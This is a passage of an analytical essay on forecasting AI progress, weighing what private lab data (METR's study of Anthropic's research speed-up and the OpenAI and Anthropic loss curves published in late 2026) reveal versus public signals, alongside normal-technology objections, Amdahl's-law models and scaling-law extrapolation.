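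How long the information stayed private is a better test. According to Brinsa, the private version of Anthropic's August risk report already put the speed-up just below 2. The public learned this on 5 November, between two and three months later, which closely fits the 2.5-month estimate. But this is a single fact that might have stayed secret for much longer if Anthropic had not given METR access, and most of the underlying evidence is still secret.

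The study is also an imperfect test of what someone would learn by working at an AI lab. METR's staff received data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, along with forecasts for a future model, and they interviewed employees. An ordinary employee might never have access to all of that.

### Were the data valuable, or had outsiders missed the signs?

There are two ways to read the size of the November updates. The private data may have been worth more than 2.5 months, or outsiders may have made too little of what was already public. Mowshowitz favours the second reading. By the time METR reported, outsiders had these signals from Anthropic:

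| Date in 2026 | Public signal |
|---|---|
| April | Staff estimate that Mythos makes them 4 times as productive |
| August | The risk report describes a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September | Chief executive Dario Amodei warns that AI is increasingly building the next generation of AI |
| 22 September | The Claude Opus 5.5 system card gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 |
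| Early November | The share-sale filing says Anthropic may soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration |

Greenblatt is a good test case because he is the kind of well-connected outsider the 2.5-month estimate describes. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He had considered the public evidence. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), he explained why he had come to expect faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. AI's time horizon on large, easy-to-check programming tasks seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only 4 times as long.

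Greenblatt did discount what Anthropic's employees said. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports the staff figure of 4 and Greenblatt's own estimate that the true gain in labour productivity was about 1.6.

Cotra's square-root model shows how much depended on that discount, if algorithms had supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress:

- A labour gain of 1.6 makes algorithmic progress 1.26 times as fast, and overall progress 1.13 to 1.18 times as fast.
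- A labour gain of 4 makes algorithmic progress twice as fast, and overall progress 1.5 to 1.67 times as fast.

The first result is at the low end of Greenblatt's range. The second is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues later derived from METR's findings. In this model, someone who believed the staff survey in April would have been nearly right about November. That doesn't make the survey reliable, and the true speed-up may still be near the top of Greenblatt's range, since METR's range extends down to 1.3.

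The system card was a stronger signal than the survey, but more ambiguous than its figure of 1.5 suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also states that the company's measures did not show a sustained doubling due to AI, and that the model was far from being able to replace its researchers. A careful reader could have concluded that the speed-up was between 1.5 and 2, a range that includes the estimate of 1.7, but a less careful reader could have found the card reassuring.

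A signal was also visible in public test scores, without data on internal models. After METR's report, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's pace of progress on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in late 2025. But the public scores are few and noisy, and they could also fit a single jump at Mythos.

Scores from internal models helped to distinguish a single jump in progress from a lasting acceleration. After a single jump, later models should improve at the old rate, but if the acceleration lasts, they should keep moving further ahead of the old trend. dprkay thinks the scores are evidence against a jump alone but fit a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The scores don't show why progress sped up, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the speedup to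 AI.

Hindsight makes public signals look clearer than they were. Later in November METR published an analysis of a sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining results, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that public information largely explained the improvement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March as the product of two years of research, and outsiders widely believed that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years before that. The explanation is plausible, and gw presents it as the hypothesis to beat, not an established fact. But gw proposed it after seeing the improvement, and explaining an improvement afterward is much easier than predicting it.

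The evidence favours Mowshowitz's reading on the size of the speed-up. Outsiders could have reached roughly the right number from public sources, and those who didn't had mostly discounted the company's statements too heavily. The private data were more useful for judging whether the acceleration would last and how much of it was due to AI. Neither reading accounts for the part of the November update that came from METR's independence.

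### Why the head start may grow

Shlegeris expected the insiders' advantage to shrink at first. OpenAI could hold GPT-4 back for seven months because it was well ahead, and competitors are probably too close for it to do that with a leading model today. But he expected the advantage to grow again if one company pulls far ahead, for example because its AI is speeding up its research. A company confident of its lead would be under less pressure to release its best model. Delaney and Acharya also point out that releasing a model that can do AI research would give competitors the same help, so the company would have a reason to withhold it.

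If delays grew longer and progress sped up, the two effects would multiply. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 AECI points a year, a one-month delay left the public about 1.1 points behind. At 29 points a year, a six-month delay would leave it 14.5 points behind, more than a year's progress at the earlier pace. Even if the head start stayed at 2.5 months, it would amount to about 6 points at the faster pace instead of 3. For this reason, Shlegeris warns that a month is not a constant unit and that 2.5 months could contain far more information during an intelligence explosion.

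Prompt releases might not close the gap either. Companies increasingly sell finished products, such as coding agents and research assistants, which reveal less about the underlying model than direct access would. The higher profit margins on these products give companies a commercial reason to prefer them. The rumours that well-connected outsiders partly rely on might also stop.

Regulation could reduce insiders' head start. Shlegeris cites California's SB 53, which requires companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally. But a report can be three months out of date before the next one arrives, which is longer than the head start he estimates. He thinks outsiders currently learn enough to make reasonable decisions. He warns that if AI progress were much faster, being two months behind could make much of their research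 irrelevant, and the public might be able to comment only after companies had made irreversible decisions.

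## The view that lab data miss the deciding questions

Many people with long timelines have doubts about what happens after AI has taken over AI research, and even unlimited access to a lab would not resolve them. They can accept everything METR reported about Anthropic and still expect AI to need decades to match experts in every field or to transform the economy. A related worry is that no data could settle the argument in advance, because both sides can explain away results they did not expect.

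### From AI research to everything else

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then grew uneasy about the forecasts that followed. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the assumption in the AI Futures Project's model that getting from a SAR to a TED-AI just takes more AI research. Under that assumption, any sign that AI is automating AI research is a sign that TED-AI is near.

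People with long timelines usually reject the assumption. They think the step depends on things outside the lab, such as collecting data in other fields. METR studied only the automation of AI research. Someone who expected AI to hit a ceiling before superintelligence has therefore, in Tadepalli's view, seen no evidence from METR that should change their mind. Tadepalli does not argue that the ceiling exists. The post calls it plausible that loosely defined tasks will hold AI back, but leaves that debate for later. (It also disputes how much of the speed-up came from AI, since Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments too.)

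*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) suggests that the ceiling might be a lack of recorded work to train on. AI systems get good at what they can practise, and for most jobs the internet holds descriptions and advice but no record of the work itself. Code is an exception because the text is the product. Reed compares training a model on writing about other jobs to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning far more from each example would not solve this problem, because the model would have no examples of the work to learn from.

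Reed doubts that simulated practice could fill the gap. AI researchers confined to a data centre could not check whether the simulation matched reality. Some of the missing information, such as what customers want from a new product, does not exist until someone offers them the product. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. An AI that improved itself only against tests would get better at the tests, but not necessarily at the abilities they are meant to measure. Reed concludes that general superintelligence cannot arrive until companies have deployed AI across the economy, but admits that the claim about missing data is partly a guess.

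### How the later links cap the total

Tadepalli's point is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will transform the economy only if three things happen in turn, and gives each a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened:

1. AI takes over AI research by 2030.
2. Within five more years, that research produces AI that is expert at everything.
3. Within another ten years, firms use that AI widely enough to transform the economy.

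The chance of all three links holding is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. If lab data make the forecaster certain of the first link, the total becomes 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. More evidence about the first link can't raise the total further, because the other two links are still at 50 percent each. To get past 50 percent overall, the forecaster would need to put each of those two above about 71 percent, assuming they are equally likely.

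No such cap applies to a negative finding. If lab data showed that AI would not take over AI research by 2030, the total would fall to zero. On the value-of-information measure, a definite answer about the first link would be worth about 25 percent of the maximum, several times the score of the best question about extinction. All of that value comes from the possible "no", because a "yes" would raise the forecast from 12.5 to 25 percent, which is closer to even odds and would leave the forecaster less sure of the outcome.

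Evidence for the first link can also widen a disagreement between forecasters. Suppose two forecasters both give the first link a 50 percent chance, but one gives the second link 90 percent and the other 10 percent. Their probabilities of expert-level AI are then 45 and 5 percent. Once both are certain of the first link, those probabilities rise to 90 and 10 percent, and the gap doubles from 40 points to 80, though neither forecaster has made a mistake. This may partly explain why Kokotajlo and Erdil still gave such different odds three weeks after METR's study.

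The argument is weaker when applied to dates. Suppose a forecaster expected a SAR in 2035 and a TED-AI fifteen years later. If METR's findings lead the forecaster to expect the SAR in 2028 instead, the expected TED-AI date moves from 2050 to 2043, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about the fifteen-year gap. The TED-AI date would stay at 2050 only if the slow work did not depend on the SAR, for example if other fields needed until 2050 to gather the necessary data regardless of progress in AI labs. Reed's account falls between these two cases. Companies can deploy today's AI and start collecting data now, but more capable AI would probably attract more customers and so collect data faster.

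Lab data may also affect the later links. Davidson updates towards shorter timelines because of METR's findings, and he also takes them as moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating once AI had taken over AI research. If that is right, the same study raises two of the probabilities that a forecaster has to multiply.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known version of the longer chain comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan, who leads a research team at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean small. They separate invention (new AI methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built on those methods) and adoption (decisions to use the products). Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move,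 and they expect the full economic effects to take decades.

In a keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan put most weight on the stage after early adoption, when organisations rearrange their work around the technology. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric generators. They gained more once they rebuilt factories around the assembly line, which took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan thinks this stage has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering. A lab can observe invention very well and innovation fairly well, but it sees little of how a hospital or an insurance company reorganises.

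The outside world may also slow invention itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and travel-booking agents, which developers can't correct until they fail in real conditions. People may not want to suffer those failures. This is close to Reed's argument, but Narayanan takes it further in the keynote, describing recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. A cancer cure discovered by AI would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

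Narayanan also thinks a company's claim to have achieved recursive self-improvement would be hard to interpret. It could mean that a model had proposed thousands of small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked, a process researchers have automated in some form for years, or that AI had replaced the creativity of the worldwide research community. A forecaster would need the lab's records to know which, so on this point the normal-technology view is a reason to want inside data.

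Narayanan applied the same reasoning to lab data in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how far it had automated its research. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that Anthropic reported Claude led more than 26 percent of this work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Narayanan replied that a company can delegate tasks to AI without automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. He also argued that faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement, and that recursive self-improvement need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

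METR's study came out less than two months later and bears directly on one of these links, since METR thought AI probably caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. So at least one of the steps Narayanan kept separate took place inside the lab, and lab data provided evidence about it. One possible answer, from Narayanan's September note, is that individual researchers' output is easy to see, but true scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. This is a fair warning about benchmark scores, but it also implies that no current measurement could show research speeding up, which makes the claim hard to test.

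Some forecasts depend on only part of the chain. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They expect society's defences to matter more for that kind of risk than the speed of adoption. Information about unreleased models is therefore much more relevant to forecasts of AI-assisted cyberattacks than to forecasts of GDP.

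### What a lab could measure about the disputed step

Labs can provide some evidence on whether skill at AI research carries over to other fields. Toner and colleagues trace the disagreement over this question largely to sample efficiency (how little data a system needs to learn a new task) and the need for serial experimentation (where each trial has to finish before anyone can design the next). They suggest measuring whether sample efficiency improves as AI does more of the research, how much training in simulation helps in the real world, and whether automated data collection works. An AI company could do much of this with its own models.

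Patel goes further and argues that general progress is already easy to measure. Patel's proposed tests include how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel expects breakthroughs to show up in many such tests at once because learning algorithms are general. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also turned out to generate images well.

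Reed had already rejected a version of this reply. Reed argues that researchers need to try learning algorithms on varied real problems to tell whether one is better than another, and an isolated data centre lacks such problems. A new video game tests learning, but it has fixed rules and a score. Success at many unfamiliar games would be evidence against a narrow ceiling, but it would reveal much less about running a company, where the right goal may be unclear.

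Sceptics also use lab data on this question. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of AI's time horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies, and finds that the forecasts were more than 30 times too high. The comparison concerns AI companies' own research, so it provides little evidence about medicine or law. But it does provide evidence from inside labs about messy work, and Naam uses it to argue for slower progress. Tadepalli is right that METR's study did not address the disputed step, but that does not mean lab data in general cannot address it.

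### The 2025 workshop and its four models

Toner and colleagues' closed-door workshop looked for observations that could decide between the camps. It lasted a day and a half and included people from leading AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Both sides were represented. Greenblatt, Wildeford and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project attended, as did Kapoor, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, and Kathleen Fisher, a former office director at the US military research agency DARPA. Discussions there later led Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and others to publish a list of points they agreed on.

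Participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four:

| Model | What happens as AI does more research | What people end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain helps AI automate more. A 20 percent boost to productivity grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000 | Almost nothing |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but the results are too small to keep progress compounding, and ability levels off early | Less and less |
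| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks but cannot do others, which then set the overall pace | The tasks AI cannot do |
| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast, but it keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make | New kinds of work |

Amdahl's law comes from computer science, where it gives the gain from speeding up only part of a program:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a* / *s*)

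Here *a* is the share of the original work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. If AI makes half of all research work 10 times faster, research as a whole speeds up by 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would be only 2 times faster. The limit is 5 times if AI speeds up 80 percent of the work, and 100 times if it speeds up 99 percent.

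This makes a single measurement of the speed-up hard to interpret. The figure of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues took from METR's study fits both a process that will stall at 2 and the early months of an explosion, in which *a* is rising from 50 percent to 99 percent.

Toner and colleagues concluded that it would be difficult to tell in advance which camp was right. In 2025, someone who expected slow progress could point out that the best models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and predict a rapid jump once engineers fixed it. The two camps also interpreted AI's successes differently. One took the growing share of tasks that AI could do as a sign that the rest would soon follow. The other replied that AI was doing the tasks that are easiest to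 specify and check, so quick success meant only that it would reach the hard ones sooner.

### Where the four models disagree

The four models make different predictions, but no single measurement distinguishes all of them. AI's share of research should keep rising in both an explosion and a fizzle, so a more useful measurement for distinguishing those two is how much capability each unit of research effort produces. This falls faster than AI can add effort in a fizzle, but stays high enough in an explosion for progress to keep accelerating.

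Records of how human researchers spend their time are better for distinguishing Amdahl's law from the expanding pie. The pattern fits Amdahl's law if the same few tasks remain for humans year after year, and the expanding pie if people keep moving to work that nobody did before. Toner and colleagues suggest watching for such moves. These records are private, as are most measurements of research effort, so under the workshop's own models, lab data should eventually be able to distinguish between the camps' views.

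Competing models of AI progress make similar predictions about its early stages. Mowshowitz reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. That finding is consistent with a coming explosion. It is also consistent with Amdahl's law if the bottleneck is the last 5 percent of the work, because nobody would notice it while people were still doing half. The finding is evidence against models in which progress should already be fizzling or a bottleneck should already be slowing the company down, but it is little evidence against models in which progress slows only once nearly all the work is automated.

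Toner and colleagues offer a partial way around this problem. They arrange research work in levels, from engineering through conducting experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. The time AI takes to move from each level to the next is some evidence of when it will reach the top, even before anyone can test it there. But they warn that data on the highest levels may not appear until shortly before full automation.

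### Can "it will hit a wall later" be refuted?

Evidence of AI progress can count against a predicted wall if the forecaster also says where the wall might be. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds that AI will hit a wall before it can take over AI research, and thinks the wall is equally likely at each of ten stages. Once AI has passed the first stage, the probability of a wall falls only from 50 to 47 percent. After five stages it is 33 percent, and after nine it is 9 percent. Early successes should therefore change a reasonable sceptic's estimate very little, but a long run of them should change it a great deal. A forecaster who adds a new stage at the end each time AI passes one can stay near 50 percent indefinitely, so no finding could change that forecaster's mind.

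AI has already passed one supposed limit in mathematics. In 2024 Patel was asking why language models, despite all their knowledge, could not connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. By November 2026, in Patel's account, AI had produced hundreds of important results and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, now points to a different limit: there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Ord may well be right, and his claim is specific enough for events to refute. But sceptics who switch to this limit should also become less confident about such limits in general, because AI has just passed one.

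The normal-technology thesis is harder to test. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reduce it to the claim that a long causal chain separates AI's abilities from its effects on society. They call this a very weak claim and admit that many readers will find it "almost tautological". In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. With that qualification, a sudden transformation would end the period the framework covers without showing that the framework had been wrong.

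Narayanan has made other claims that evidence could prove wrong. In the keynote, he predicts that nothing a company achieves in a lab, explicitly including recursive self-improvement, will suddenly put everyone out of work. In the September note, he expects no sudden jump even if AI could do every task in most cognitive jobs, because people would still do the work that connects the tasks. AI companies could be an early test of this second prediction, since they are automating their own jobs first. For the test to be fair, someone would need to define connecting work beforehand, because otherwise whatever people still do would seem to confirm the prediction.

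The same standard applies to people who expect an explosion, who can always say that it will begin with the next model. The AI Futures Project published probabilities, so its forecasts could be refuted. METR's findings implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under the project's August model, and everyone could see that the model had missed. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, say in their original essay that they describe the outcome they consider the median and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so it is difficult to say how far any particular lab finding should change their view.

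## How capable the next models will be and how efficiently they train

Outsiders have to predict how good the next models will be by extending trends in published scores, while a company about to train one can run experiments, changing one thing at a time and repeating any result it doubts. Labs have more experimental control over this question than over any other disputed question about timelines, so private data are most useful here.

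The experiments predict pretraining loss better than anything else. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But before selling a model, companies train it further, largely with reinforcement learning, and forecasts of what this later training will add are much less reliable.

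### From small models to a large one

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how these predictions are scored with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct tokens in a test text. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

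As training compute grows, loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law:

loss = floor + A × compute<sup>−b</sup>

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict every word of a text. A is the distance above the floor at one unit of compute, and b determines how quickly more compute closes that distance. A lab trains several small models with the same recipe, finds the three values that best fit their losses, and puts the compute of the planned large run into the formula to predict that run's loss.

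Suppose a lab trains three small models and gets the losses in the first three rows below (all the numbers are invented).

| Compute | Loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| 100 units | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 units | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 units (predicted) | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.20. If each further hundredfold increase lowers it by half as much as the one before, the third will lower it by 0.10, to 0.70, and the loss will never fall below 0.60. In the formula, the floor is 0.60, A is 0.80 and b is about 0.15.

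Small errors grow when a lab extrapolates this far. If the third model had scored 0.81, the same method would predict 0.72 for the large run instead of 0.70, and put the floor at 0.64. On the original curve, going from 0.72 to 0.70 takes more than three times the compute. More small models would reduce the error. The floor is harder to estimate because the lab must infer it from models that are still well above it.

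OpenAI made the best-known prediction of this kind. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes fitting the formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction soon after the large run began, without using any results from it, and the final loss matched closely. The company also predicted fairly well how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in a programming test, but it warned that some abilities were still hard to predict. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

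### Measuring a better recipe

The same curves let a lab measure training efficiency. In the invented example, the old recipe reaches a loss of 0.80 with 10,000 units of compute. Suppose a new recipe reaches 0.77 with the same amount. The old recipe would need about 29,000 units to reach 0.77, according to its curve, so the new recipe has a compute multiplier of about 2.9.

A careful lab repeats the comparison at several sizes, because a multiplier can change with scale. If the multiplier is 4 at 100 units and 3 at 10,000, it shrinks by a quarter with each hundredfold increase, and the lab should expect about 2.25 at a million.

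A measured multiplier for training efficiency can considerably change a forecast of effective compute. Suppose a lab's next large run will use four times the compute of last year's. Outsiders assume efficiency will improve 1.5 times, as it did in earlier years, so they expect six times the effective compute. The lab has measured a multiplier of 3, so it expects twelve times. If six times is a normal year's progress, the extra factor of two equals nearly five months of progress, and the lab knows its next model will be that far ahead of the outsiders' trend.

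The forecast for three years ahead depends on whether the large gain repeats, which the lab has not measured. If it happens only once, the lab will still be about five months ahead of the trend, compared with fourteen months if every year brings a gain of the same size. An experiment on this year's recipe gives little information about which will happen.

Comparing losses works less well when the two recipes use different training data. A model that has read more code will predict code better, whether or not it is more capable in general. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, faced this problem when comparing public training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss, which made the results noisier. Better data improved scores as much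 as using 12 times the compute, and better methods as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or almost doubled each year.

That experiment shows that outsiders can make such comparisons themselves, but far below the scale that matters. Its largest models used 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, nearly 600,000 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. A company can make the same comparison with its own data, using models much closer in size to the one it plans to build.

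Outsiders can also estimate efficiency from finished models. Epoch AI combines its capabilities index with estimates of training compute to estimate statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. Any error in the compute estimates carries over to the result. If outsiders think a model took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations when it took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, they will underestimate its efficiency by a factor of four.

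机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a December statement in which Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and often far less. Kaplan added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single run, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This matters for forecasts that progress will slow when training runs stop growing. McCandlish's compute figure is also a good example of private information that a company can reveal in one sentence but that outsiders could not have established.

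### The loss curves of late 2026

Companies had long kept their loss curves secret, but on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's curve in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He admitted that it would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. OpenAI had tracked the loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

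The curve runs from GPT-3.5 to a model that OpenAI has not released. OpenAI tested all the models on code from its own codebase that it had held out of their training data. The table gives some of the losses, reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and by 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

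| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

People had argued for years about whether pretraining had stopped producing gains, and the curve shows directly what happened at OpenAI. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although nearly three years separate them. OpenAI's progress over that time therefore came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining then improved quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. People who said in 2025 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were largely right, though anyone who expected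 the stall to last was wrong.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges it had only a small amount of held-out code. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Neither the small sample nor the change in tokenization obviously explains such a sharp bend in 2026.

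Forecasts depend heavily on which line is used. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, where a model gives the correct token about a 50% chance. At the pace since February, the company's loss would fall from 0.732 to that range in two and a half to four months, by early 2027. At the earlier pace, it would reach 0.70 in spring 2028 and 0.68 a year later. The timing also depends on OpenAI's decisions. The Rupture Brief reports that the company paused training of its most capable models in September.

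A forecaster choosing between the two lines would need to know why loss began to fall faster. If gw is right that OpenAI fixed a stalled pretraining programme and applied two years of research at once, the fast pace should end when the backlog runs out. gw adds that the first model to benefit came only five or six months before the pretraining behind GPT-6.2, enough time for one or two larger runs. If better research methods caused the change, the pace could last. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would show how much of the drop came from larger runs and how much from better recipes. OpenAI must have the numbers for that chart but has not published them.

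Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve. Its first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Kaplan also published recent models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index. The figures below are from 机器之心.

| Anthropic model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
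| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The November model, the strongest that Anthropic uses internally, scores 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best public model. That lead is about three months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, and is much larger than the 1.6 to 1.7 points that dprkay found in METR's chart.

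Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was smaller than OpenAI's. It fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, and about twice as fast from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the acceleration, because the unreleased model would have a later date if it were dated by its release.

### Why the two curves cannot be compared

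The companies' figures can't be compared directly, because each company tested its models on its own code, and some code is much more predictable than other code. A direct comparison would imply that Claude 1 predicted text far better in 2023, at 0.313, than OpenAI's best model did in late 2026, at 0.732, which is implausible.

The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one model splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. The second looks 20 percent better, but only because it splits the same text into more tokens, which are each easier to predict on average.

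The direction and timing of changes in one company's loss curve are still informative if the company keeps the test the same. Comparing companies would require them to test their models on the same unseen text and divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of characters. Researchers already do this with open-weight models. Until the big companies do it too, their loss curves can't show which is ahead or whether one has found a better training recipe.

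### When loss stays flat and ability rises

Kaplan used both companies' models to show how much a model's loss leaves out. The table combines the losses and AECI scores that 机器之心 reported with scores on Epoch AI's public index. Losses are comparable only within a company. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the informal name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
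|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |

The three Sonnets gained 10.5 AECI points in eight months with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's usual pace for that period would have produced a gain of about 9. Later training thus accounted for a full eight months of normal progress, which a forecast based on loss alone would have missed.

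Such a forecast would have been even more wrong about GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text, yet o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index and almost 10 higher on the public one. The public index supports Kaplan's point without relying on Anthropic's unpublished tests, and Epoch AI's margins of error for the two models do not overlap. o3 is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 is not, so they differ in how they work on a problem as well as in what they learned from text. OpenAI notes that reasoning step by step before answering does not lower a model's perplexity.

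Improvements in loss and ability have also sped up at different times. The best score on the public index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI associates the change with reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In 2026 OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but its index scores did not accelerate nearly as much. A given drop in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in index score, so a lab that knows the next model's loss to two decimal places still has to estimate how capable the model will be.

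### Half the progress at a fixed loss

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov tried to measure how much ability rises when loss does not fall. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Because the weights were open, Ivanov could test every underlying pretrained model on the same texts, all written after the models' training data ended, and correct for differences in tokens.

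Ivanov then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from the loss of the pretrained model and the release date of the finished one. The formula explains 90 percent of the variation in scores. If two models have the same loss, it predicts that one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher. That is 52 percent of the best open-weight models' total improvement of 13.3 points a year, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent.

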